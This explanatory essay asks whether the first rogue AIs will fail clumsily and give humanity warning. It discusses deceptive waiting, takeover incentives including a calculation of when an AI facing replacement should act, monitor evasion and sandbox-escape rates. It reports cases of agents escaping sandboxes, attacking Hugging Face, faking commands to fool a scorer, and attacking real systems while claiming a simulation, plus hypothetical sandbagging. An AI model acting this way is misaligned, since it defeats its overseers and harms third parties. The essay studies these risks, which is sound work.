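# John Schilling's expectation that early rogue AIs will fail and serve as warnings

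## What does John Schilling expect of the first rogue AIs?

John Schilling, an aerospace engineer, expects that the first artificial intelligence (AI) systems to turn against people will act too early and with poor plans, and that people will catch them. Humanity would then have a warning, perhaps many, before any AI was able to succeed. This prediction matters to the debate over AI risk because, if he is right, engineers can learn to control dangerous AI by studying what went wrong, roughly as they learned to build aircraft. Otherwise, they need a working method before the first serious failure.

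Schilling specializes in missile and spacecraft propulsion, according to his biography at 38 North, a site that publishes analysis of North Korea. He has a doctorate in astronautical engineering from the University of Southern California and has since worked mainly on American space programs, both civil and military. He shared his views on AI less formally, in the comment sections of two blogs by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten. These blogs attract many comments. For example, Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which attacked the plans of the newly founded laboratory OpenAI, drew 798 responses. Alexander argued with his readers in the thread, and the commenters included an academic AI researcher who knew many of the people involved in OpenAI.

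### The terms of the argument

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can be minor and need not set the AI against anyone, as when a program cheats on a test to raise its score. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts against the people meant to control it, for instance by evading a shutdown. Most of what a rogue AI might do is far less extreme than a takeover attempt, which is an AI's effort to gain lasting power over humanity, whether or not it succeeds.

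A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to act on the danger. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers and plans to replace it next month. The agent copies itself to a rented machine abroad and deletes the logs, but overlooks the rental bill. An accountant asks about the charge, the company shuts the copy down, and newspapers report the story. This is a warning shot even if no legislature ever considers it. The definition says "could" because if only events that persuaded people counted, warning shots would be persuasive by definition. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* accordingly separates the question of whether such an event will happen from whether it will succeed, meaning that it leads to effective action.

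Real cases are less clear than the one with the accountant. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists many warning signs that have already appeared. In one, an OpenAI model lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The piece still concludes that warning shots are unlikely to be clear.

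Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. An AI has a decisive strategic advantage when it has enough power to disempower all of humanity if it tries. The first critical try is the first time that AIs could take over if they chose to, when nobody could undo a failure of alignment. Schilling's expectation is about what happens before then. An AI that waits deceptively behaves well while it is weak so that it can act later from strength. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the moment it stops behaving well the "treacherous turn".

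### What Schilling wrote

Schilling's original comment on early rogue AIs is not available to check, so his position appears here only in paraphrase and without a date. The thread of 17 December 2015 below *Should AI Be Open?* does include a comment on automation under his name, but it is about drones.

Another commenter, Hackworth, had argued that armed forces increasingly treat human beings as the weak point, with drones as the plainest example, and that automation makes mistakes rarer but more serious and harder to spot. Schilling answered that drones had done the reverse. The pilot of an F-16 used to decide on a bombing, possibly with the help of a forward air controller, a soldier on the ground who directs aircraft to their targets. A drone also has a pilot, who now works with the controller, an intelligence analyst or two, perhaps a commanding officer and often a lawyer. Schilling credited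 their involvement with far fewer deaths and a smaller risk that the dead were innocent civilians. He then wished his opponents luck against "the evil forces of Skynet", the military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and joked that one can defeat any morally dubious AI by asking it to play tic-tac-toe.

Schilling's reasoning in the comment fits the expectation, though the comment contains no forecast about misaligned AI. He tests a story about automation against how an organization actually runs its equipment, and finds that people who field a dangerous machine assign more people to watch it. The drone case applies only partly to AI, because a drone in 2015 had a pilot, whereas companies buy AI agents largely so that nobody has to operate them.

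### The argument in four steps

Getting from "the first rogue AIs will be incompetent" to "humanity will have a warning" requires several premises. The following list is a reconstruction, not Schilling's own wording.

1. The ability of AI systems grows gradually and unevenly, so that weak and lopsided systems are in use for some time before strong ones.
2. Some misaligned systems act against people before they are able to win.
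3. Their attempts fail, and people notice.
4. People respond, soon enough and well enough to make a capable attempt less likely to succeed.

Gradual growth matters because AIs would then pass through a range of ability in which they can do alarming harm but cannot win. How many months or years they would spend in that range is perhaps the most important unknown in the argument. Alexander thought the period could be very short. In *Should AI Be Open?* he pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, and then only tens of thousands of years to get to people with nuclear weapons. Once researchers had found the few principles behind a cow's intelligence, he suggested, the rest might be a matter of simulating more neurons. He described a "hard takeoff", the extreme form of a fast one, as a toy AI with the intelligence of a cow on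 January 1 that is building a ring around the sun a month later. A takeoff that fast would leave no time for a warning shot. A reader called Gbdub objected that brain size cannot be all that matters, or blue whales would have a space program, and that adding neurons to a cow's brain may only make a really smart cow.

Uneven abilities widen the range of capability in which an AI can get into serious trouble without endangering civilization. For example, a system might write excellent code but have little idea what an accountant will question. Schilling's expectation depends on AIs like this, which can attempt more than they have the judgment to carry out.

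The premise about acting early requires only that some misaligned AIs be rash. If many developers run many systems, each with its own flaws, the first to act will tend to be the most impatient or the most mistaken about its chances, and a more careful system has no obvious way to stop it. The premise fails if practically every misaligned AI capable of alarming people also has the sense to practice deceptive waiting.

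Schilling's expectation that people will notice seems more likely to hold if there are many attempts. If each attempt has an even chance of going unnoticed, the chance that ten independent attempts all go unnoticed is about one in a thousand (0.5 to the tenth power). But AI systems are not independent. Thousands of copies of one model share the same skills and blind spots, and their overseers may all rely on the same monitoring software, so a trick that works once will probably work again. The chance that people notice therefore depends more on how varied the systems are than on how many attempts they make.

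A rogue AI's failure can also serve as a warning only if people recognize the danger in it. Alexander's example of a computer doing what nobody meant was Google Maps, which has occasionally routed drivers over the edge of a cliff. Google quietly patches such errors, and everyone involved correctly treats them as faults in a map program rather than a danger to humanity. A rogue AI's clumsy first attempt could look much like one of these faults from outside.

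Two readers of the same post disagreed about how people would respond to early failures. Ryan's view was close to Schilling's. He expected a rush to deploy weak AIs, some of which would misbehave, and thought the first consequence bad enough to make the news would lead the public to insist on near-certain safety, as it does with radiation. Dirdle expected the same small failures to create false confidence. A laboratory would fix a bug in an AI as clever as a flatworm, then one in an AI as clever as a rat, and each fix would seem to prove that the laboratory could handle bugs. If a human-level AI then had a bug, the laboratory might not get the chance to release a fix.

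Which of them is right probably depends on the failure. A failure that injures strangers and that its makers cannot explain should work more or less as Ryan thought, but one that a company finds in its own tests and fixes the same week seems more likely to reassure people. A competent company will make sure that most failures are of the second kind. This is awkward for Schilling's argument, because the better people are at catching early rogue AIs, the less catching them may frighten anyone.

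Alexander accepted a conditional version of the last two steps, though for people who misuse AI and not for rogue systems. He wrote that a government would probably act if it saw somebody become a quarter as powerful as itself, so a challenger could win only by growing too fast for the government to notice or respond. On this view, he disagrees with an optimist like Schilling mostly about how fast a challenger could grow.

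The four premises also have to hold together. The chance that the warning arrives and does its work is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

Someone who gives each of these four steps an 80 percent chance ends up with a 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, chance that all four happen. So one can think every step is likely and still expect at least one to fail. That failure would not necessarily lead to a takeover, because misaligned AIs may turn out to be rare, or developers may solve the problem without having had a warning.

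### The engineering outlook

Schilling's expectation makes most sense as the product of an engineer's experience. People who build complicated hardware learn that the first version usually fails, and that plans run into obstacles no one could have foreseen by thinking alone. This explanation is mostly an inference from Schilling's trade. His drone comment supports it only loosely, by showing a preference for practice over theory.

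His published work shows the same preference for judging ability by demonstrated performance. *A Revised Assessment of the North Korean KN-08 ICBM* (2013) concerned a mobile intercontinental missile that North Korea had displayed in Pyongyang. Schilling judged the displayed missiles to be clearly mock-ups, but consistent with a real development program, and he took them as some evidence of the country's intentions. He estimated the performance of a working version from the country's known capabilities, particularly its recent successful launch of the Unha-3 rocket. The Unha-3 is also a fair example of how first versions go, since it broke up soon after liftoff on its first launch, in April 2012, and reached orbit on its second, that December.

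A takeover attempt would also be a first version, since nobody has ever done it. Other readers of *Should AI Be Open?* pressed this point harder than Schilling did there. NN observed that thousands of very smart people had spent years planning to turn Iraq into a prosperous democracy and had failed catastrophically. Even space missions, whose planners can go over every step, have ended in disaster because of things no one had considered. Marc Whipple added that the world of 2015 did not have enough mobile robots for even a Skynet-level AI to run it, though he granted that this might change before such an AI existed. Viliam described a scheming AI that would not need robots, because it could pay or deceive people into working for it without their knowing what they were working for. That is a good answer to Whipple, but each recruit may grow suspicious, which somewhat strengthens the case that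 somebody would notice.

The best reply to the engineers came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became well known for his AI forecasts. He wrote that taking over the world would be easy for someone with ten thousand geniuses living in their head, all devoted to that person's goals and each experiencing a thousand years for every second that passes outside. NN called this nonsense, arguing that luck decides most large and risky ventures. Kokotajlo himself raised the stronger objection that an early AI would not have the computing power to think that fast, and that by the time its human handlers had built enough machines for it, they would also have checked that it was safe. He thought this was a fair argument for a slow takeoff, but not an argument against the power of intelligence.

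That seems right, and it shows how much the engineering outlook depends on the premise of gradual growth. Unforeseen obstacles defeat a planner with one attempt and little time, but only delay one who can fail, find out why and try again. North Korea's rocket builders did so within eight months, even though the whole world knew of the first failure and objected to the second launch. A rogue AI that people catch and shut down has no such time to learn from its failure, but its developers do, and so, in a sense, does the next AI, which may well have read about the case in its training data.

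## Would a weak misaligned AI act, or wait until it could win?

Schilling's argument depends on some misaligned AIs misjudging their chances or having too much to lose by waiting. If many developers train many different systems, a few such AIs will probably exist. But if most of the world's AIs are near copies of one another, they may all wait, and the first attempt people see may be a capable one.

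### The most overconfident AI moves first

The blogger titotal argues that weak AIs will act first, and calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a player in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft. While his team is planning an attack, Leeroy charges in alone and ruins the plan. In the same way, titotal expects foolish AIs to attack early and alert humanity to the cleverer ones.

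To illustrate this, titotal simulated 1,000 AIs that all secretly plan to take over. Each has to guess how many years of preparation would give it a good chance of winning, say 80 percent. The right answer is ten years, and the guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two, so most of the AIs are roughly right. But the AI with the lowest guess attacks first. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is usually a little more than three standard deviations below the average. In titotal's runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years and never close to ten.

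With only ten plotters, the first attack most often came after 7.5 years, which is still too early. When there were only three, titotal found a decent chance that it would come on time. This is because each AI is as likely to guess too high as too low, so the first attack is early unless every AI guesses too high. The chance of that is one in eight for three AIs, but less than one in a thousand for ten.

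In another version, developers released better models over five years. The preparation an AI needed fell from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses fell from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The AIs did better when titotal spread the releases over fifty years, started the preparation time at 100 years and made the guesses much more accurate relative to it. The early AIs' plans then took so long that later models overtook them. When the preparation time started at 70 years instead, the first attack was premature again.

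titotal offered these simulations as illustrations rather than forecasts. They also leave out the fight itself. They show that the first attacker is unprepared by its own standard, but not that it loses.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent AIs, each with a 1 percent chance of success if it tried to take over. If one in 200 misjudges its odds and acts, there will be five attempts on average.

- The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent.
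- The chance that a given AI both acts and wins is 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005. The chance that none of them wins is therefore 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Humanity almost certainly gets a warning, but has about a one in twenty chance of losing to one of the AIs that act too early. That risk grows quickly as the AIs become more capable. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 39 percent of the time.

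If the 1,000 AIs are instead copies that share one judgment, there is a 99.5 percent chance that the judgment is sound, so none of them acts and there is no warning. In the remaining 0.5 percent of cases, all 1,000 act at once, and together they may have a much better chance of winning than any one would alone.

The real world is somewhere between these cases. Copies of one model share its general tendencies, but they work with different instructions, tools and information, and a single unlucky combination could be enough to make one go rogue. Developers also look for rash models before release. The better they are at removing them, the more capable the first rogue AI to get past them is likely to be. This screening works against titotal's principle, although a rash model that developers catch in the laboratory may itself be a warning.

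### When a poor chance is better than none

Even an AI that judges its odds correctly may have a reason to act early. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described when an AI would rationally try to take over. It must be able to plan, carry out its plans and see routes to power. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period. An AI that only wants to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. Finally, its incentives must favor the attempt. These depend on its chance of success, how much it would gain, how bad failure would be, what it could get by behaving well, and whether it objects to the necessary means, such as lying or killing.

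Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that takeover will be very easy for some AIs. A weak AI, unlike one that is almost sure to win, cannot ignore what would happen if it failed.

Leaving aside any objection to the means, let W be the value the AI places on winning, F the value it places on a failed attempt, and B the value of its best alternative, including a later attempt. With a chance *p* of success, it should act now if

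*p*W + (1 − *p*)F > B, which means *p* > (B − F)/(W − F).

Again with made-up numbers, suppose winning is worth 100 and failure 0, and the AI has a 50 percent chance of surviving, with its goals intact, until it could win 80 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40, so it should act now only if its chance of winning now is above 40 percent. But if its developers are about to replace it, its chance of surviving that long may be only 1 percent. Waiting is then worth 0.8, so it should act now even if its chance of winning is only 1 percent.

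This replacement pressure supports Schilling's expectation, since developers replace their models often. But even a mild aversion to getting caught can offset it. If the AI rates getting caught as slightly worse than ordinary replacement, say −10, it needs an almost 10 percent chance of success before it should act. It might have this aversion because developers who caught it would look for the same flaw in its successors. Also, an AI that expects its successors to share its goals loses little when they replace it.

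An AI with modest aims has less reason to wait. If it cares only about finishing tonight's task, it might go rogue by stealing computing power, without considering a takeover or caring whether it is shut down tomorrow.

### The treacherous turn

In Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI can turn against its operators without any change in its goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, explains that the AI seems friendly so that its operators have less reason to shut it down or modify it, and that this motive disappears once it can resist them. Years of good behavior are therefore weak evidence of how the AI will behave later.

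In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Scott Alexander compared a weak misaligned AI to an American sleeper agent whose only purpose in life is to help the Soviet Union. A foolish agent would call for surrender in the town square or set off a homemade bomb at the nearest military base, while a clever one would act like a patriot, spend years getting into the CIA and wait for a chance to pass on secrets. Alexander observed that few people manage this, because most are bad liars and would probably never carry out a plan that starts with five years of work they hate. An AI might not have these weaknesses, in which case, he wrote, people who wait for an alarming failure "will wait in vain".

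An AI could also give no warning even if it deceives no one. Suppose it wants to make people smile, and pleasing them is the best method it can find. It will sincerely help them until it is capable enough to find a better method that doesn't need their consent. Its overseers could read all its thoughts the day before it finds that method and see nothing wrong.

Waiting also biases the evidence that people can collect. The rogue AIs they catch are the ones that did not wait or failed to stay hidden while waiting, so even many clumsy failures would not show that all misaligned AIs are clumsy.

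The order in which AIs acquire different skills may matter more than how fast they improve. In a discussion started by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, one participant distinguished the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive and to judge whether a takeover would work yet. Even if all three improve gradually, the first takeover attempt should succeed if AIs can deceive and judge their odds before they can take over, because no AI will try until it is ready. The participant compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of them have turned against the captain, so the captain may see no failed mutiny before the successful one.

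AIs may well become skilled at deception early, since they can learn it from human writing and practice it in ordinary conversation. Judging the odds of a successful takeover is harder, because no AI has past attempts to learn from and, as titotal pointed out, experiments would risk exposure. But an AI could wait without an accurate estimate, as long as it was cautious enough to hold off whenever it was unsure.

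Hubinger argued that advanced AIs will be too similar for one to act rashly and expose the others. Developers copy systems, use one generation to help build the next, and train new models from old ones. Each practice can pass on the same misaligned goals. If the first advanced AI is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, a population of similar AIs could wait for the best moment and turn against people together. The prospect of being replaced would give them little reason to act sooner, because their successors would probably have the same goals.

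Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that AIs would be so alike. Developers train models further for very different tasks, which could give the models different goals. Even very similar AIs could be deceptive but incompetent, or could gamble because a new system was about to replace them. A researcher might also demonstrate the deception convincingly. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI able to deceive could also hide that it was deceptive.

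Hubinger answered that developers would presumably discover an AI too clumsy to hide its deception, and would not deploy it. He reserved the term "warning shot" for obvious harm in the real world, so he did not apply it to such a discovery. Shah did, because the discovery could convince experts. Shah's usage seems better because a laboratory result can alarm people who can act on it, though far fewer people will hear about it than about a disaster.

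Shah's best reply was that AIs have many reasons to deceive people short of taking over the world. Humans constantly deceive one another for money or convenience, with no prospect of ruling the world. The participant who made the mutiny analogy objected that an AI caught stealing from its company would lose its chance to do more, so a patient AI wouldn't steal. That is true of a patient AI with large ambitions, but many humans steal even though they have a great deal to lose.

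Shah gave rough probabilities for the different kinds of warning. He assumed that AI abilities grow without a sudden jump, and that nobody has solved the problem in practice by the time AIs capable of the harm in question do a significant share of the work. He put 95 percent on minor damage or loss of trust, 90 percent on acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement, 60 percent on major damage, such as an AI blowing up a building after hiding its plan from everyone, and only 20 percent on an AI trying and failing to take over the world. On these numbers, Schilling is very likely right if crimes such as embezzlement count as warnings, but probably wrong if only failed takeovers do.

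### Stumbling before learning to lie

In 2016, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to the idea of a treacherous turn. He argued that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". His objection led to the idea of a "sordid stumble", which holds that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it becomes able to hide them.

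A stumble is more likely the longer an AI has bad values without being a good liar. Developers should have many chances to notice if this lasts for months of training and testing, but they could easily miss it if it lasts for an afternoon. Goertzel's point about the web of lies also seems weaker for an AI that is waiting, because until it acts it can do its work well and answer almost every question truthfully.

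Alexander's case for optimism does not depend on an AI failing at any particular time. He expected many generations of AI between the chatbots of 2023 and any system able to kill everyone, including some as smart as the greatest human scientists. He suggested, for example, that genius-level AI might arrive in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s. People could learn from each generation's failures, and a fix that worked for one should at least partly work for the next. The intermediate AIs could also help, for example by developing vaccines against a virus before a hostile AI could turn it into a weapon.

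Alexander recognized that the same generations could be full of sleeper agents. Developers would then fix the faults that make an AI look stupid but miss the ones that make it disloyal. He thought the outcome depended largely on when AIs become coherent, meaning they consistently pursue one goal rather than follow a loose collection of habits. He expected humanity to die if this happened at an IQ of about 150, but to muddle through if it happened nearer 1,000. An incoherent AI can still do harm, but it is unlikely to keep up a deception for years.

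### Can models tell a test from real use?

An AI that hides its intentions while it waits has to recognize its chance to act. If it mistakes a test for real use and attacks, its developers will catch it. Current models often suspect that they are being tested, but they are still poor at telling tests from real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, studies how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving AI. A monitor is typically another AI that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini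 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model that often suspects it is being tested may still be bad at telling tests from real use. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of tests but also in 90 percent of real jobs, its suspicion would carry almost no information. A misaligned AI like that might behave well nearly everywhere because it suspected a test, which would make it safer for the moment but less likely to give anyone a warning.

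Some evidence suggests that awareness of a test can improve a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. A model would need this kind of sensitivity to tests to wait deceptively, although peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. Without the added line, Fable 5.2 still cheated about a third of the time on a task that peralice described as a very obvious trap.

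Anthropic has also looked for test awareness inside its models. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had offered little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, the 43 percent figure does not show that the model was hiding anything.

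At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A model hiding bad aims should do better in tests, so these results look more like confusion than strategy.

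Models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. Mythos 5 tried to attack real outsiders during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, invalidly, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is nearly the opposite of deceptive waiting, since a waiting AI would behave especially well when it thought it was in a test. It is closer to the rash and mistaken AI that Schilling expects.

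These results all concern behavior within a task, but an AI waiting for power would need an aim that lasts across many tasks, perhaps for months. The results do not show that any model has such an aim, but they cannot rule it out, because a model that was waiting successfully would look much like one without that aim.

The evidence that models are becoming able to hide what they do is stronger. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards and asked it to escape, so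 the result measures ability rather than inclination.

AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. The written reasoning of an AI with this ability might not reveal that it had considered whether to wait. But a plan to take over the world would presumably need far more than 40 minutes of thought, and AISI still considers monitoring useful against misbehavior that takes long reasoning. The monitors also caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. Clumsy plots are therefore still fairly easy to catch, but the researchers saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

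## Have early AI failures been caught, and has anyone acted on them?

Known AI failures can show how long people took to notice them and how much luck was involved, but not what share of all failures people catch, because the ones nobody noticed aren't counted. In the worst cases of 2026, people took anywhere from days to months to notice. The companies involved then changed how they test and monitor their models, but there is much less evidence that governments acted.

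### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and some came from its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

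Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but it let them use an internal service for installing software. The agents turned this service into a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private data.

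Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Cotra and Wijk work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

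Hugging Face and OpenAI first believed that the agents wanted the test answers. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had without attacking Hugging Face.

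### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, flagged it, and the company cut the agents off about two days after they first got into its servers. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still did not know whose AI had attacked it. Its investigators had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

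OpenAI did not detect its agents' activity until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. By then the agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day, partly because it found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and made the matter public on July 21.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, where they found that agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials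 and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. Tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

The agents had not hidden any of this very well. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It later estimated that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This case seems to fit fairly well with Schilling's expectation that early rogue AIs will be easy to catch, but people still have to check for them and understand what they find.

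### Does the attack fit Schilling's picture?

The attack can look like an ordinary security lapse. OpenAI gave skilled hacking models a hacking task, removed safeguards that might have made them refuse, and left them connected to a service that had internet access. For decades, programs have done damage that their programmers never intended. On this reading, the remedy is to run such tests on machines with no network connection. The attack would then be weak evidence about how models with their normal safeguards would behave.

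Others find it alarming because no human chose the target. Some agents recognized that they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then went back to looking for the solution. Another called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined. The missing safeguards help explain why nothing stopped them, but not why so many used a gap in the sandbox to attack a stranger.

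The first reading is better advice about running tests, but the second describes the agents more accurately. They were rogue AIs, because they acted against the controls people had placed on them. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they were attempting a takeover. An AI with a goal as narrow as passing a test has little reason to wait for a better moment. The attack is therefore good evidence for Schilling's claim that some misaligned AIs will act early, but poor evidence about what an AI that wanted power would do.

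The agents' abilities were as uneven as Schilling's argument requires. They found flaws that professional engineers had missed, but they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, blocked one another's work and sometimes crashed their own runs while experimenting. They also discussed their plans in more or less readable English on a service that OpenAI controlled.

Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied, an agent had run one command but made it look as if it had run another. The examples they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. So the fact that people caught these agents is only weak evidence that they would catch agents determined to deceive them.

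### Failures that took longer to find

Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's disclosure. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest of the three dated from April. According to The State of AI, Anthropic said two of the three organizations had not noticed. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

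The worst of the four involved Claude Mythos 5. An outside company had built the test and told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly left it connected to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it believed the environment was simulated.

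Anthropic at first largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic later concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

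That change of mind matters because the events looked like a badly configured test in July and like a fault in the model in September, and only the second interpretation gives anyone a reason to worry about the next model. Anthropic also found that one of its newer types of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims that nothing was real misled the monitor too. Monitors that can block actions as they happen did better.

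An AI's failure is even harder to notice when the AI does less than it could. Suppose a model objects to some kinds of safety research and quietly does them badly. It might complete 15 percent of a set of difficult coding tasks when its developers describe them as ordinary programming, but only 10 percent of equally difficult tasks when they describe them as safety research.

A poor result on a difficult task usually looks like a lack of ability, so a pattern like this may become clear only over many tasks. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time cannot compare results across tasks. Telling a 10 percent rate from a 15 percent rate takes almost 700 independent tasks of each kind by common statistical standards (a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference).

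Such a model would be very different from the rash attacker Schilling expects. Even if its developers noticed the pattern, a gap of five percentage points probably wouldn't frighten the public.

### Who decides what counts as a warning?

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that a failed attempt looks harmless because it failed. Nobody can point to the catastrophe it would have caused, so people judge it by what they already believed and use "warning shot" to mean whatever convinces them.

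A little probability shows why this can happen even to reasonable people. Evidence should change the odds of a claim by the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

A clumsy, unsuccessful attack by an AI is fairly likely if AIs will soon be able to cause a catastrophe, but also if they will remain clumsy for decades. If it is twice as likely in the first case, then seeing such an attack should move someone who gave that case a 10 percent chance to about 18 percent, and someone who gave it 90 percent to about 95. They would still disagree almost as much as before.

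The reactions to the Hugging Face attack partly support Gwern's view. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot and concluded that the world needs better safeguards and, where necessary, slower progress. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's first disclosure that it "proves a point we've long believed", namely that AI safety requires openness and broad access to AI. OpenAI keeps its best models closed and Hugging Face distributes open ones, so each company probably interpreted the attack to fit its existing position.

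But an event can be more informative if it contradicts a prediction someone made beforehand. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) listed five things she had gotten wrong before investigating. For example, she had expected a few separate escapes rather than hundreds of cooperating agents, and had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. The attack changed her mind on these points, but she was not a skeptic before it, since she already expected AI to advance extremely fast.

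People have also attributed to METR the view that this may be the last warning shot, but it comes from the subtitle of Cotra's post, "It's a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". She wrote that her opinions did not represent her employer or her fellow investigators. She reasoned that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better and that companies could hide the problem. She thought that within six months agents would probably be able to maintain a secret, lasting presence inside an AI company. One can accept this forecast of what agents will be able to do without accepting that they will do it or that nobody would notice.

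### Near misses

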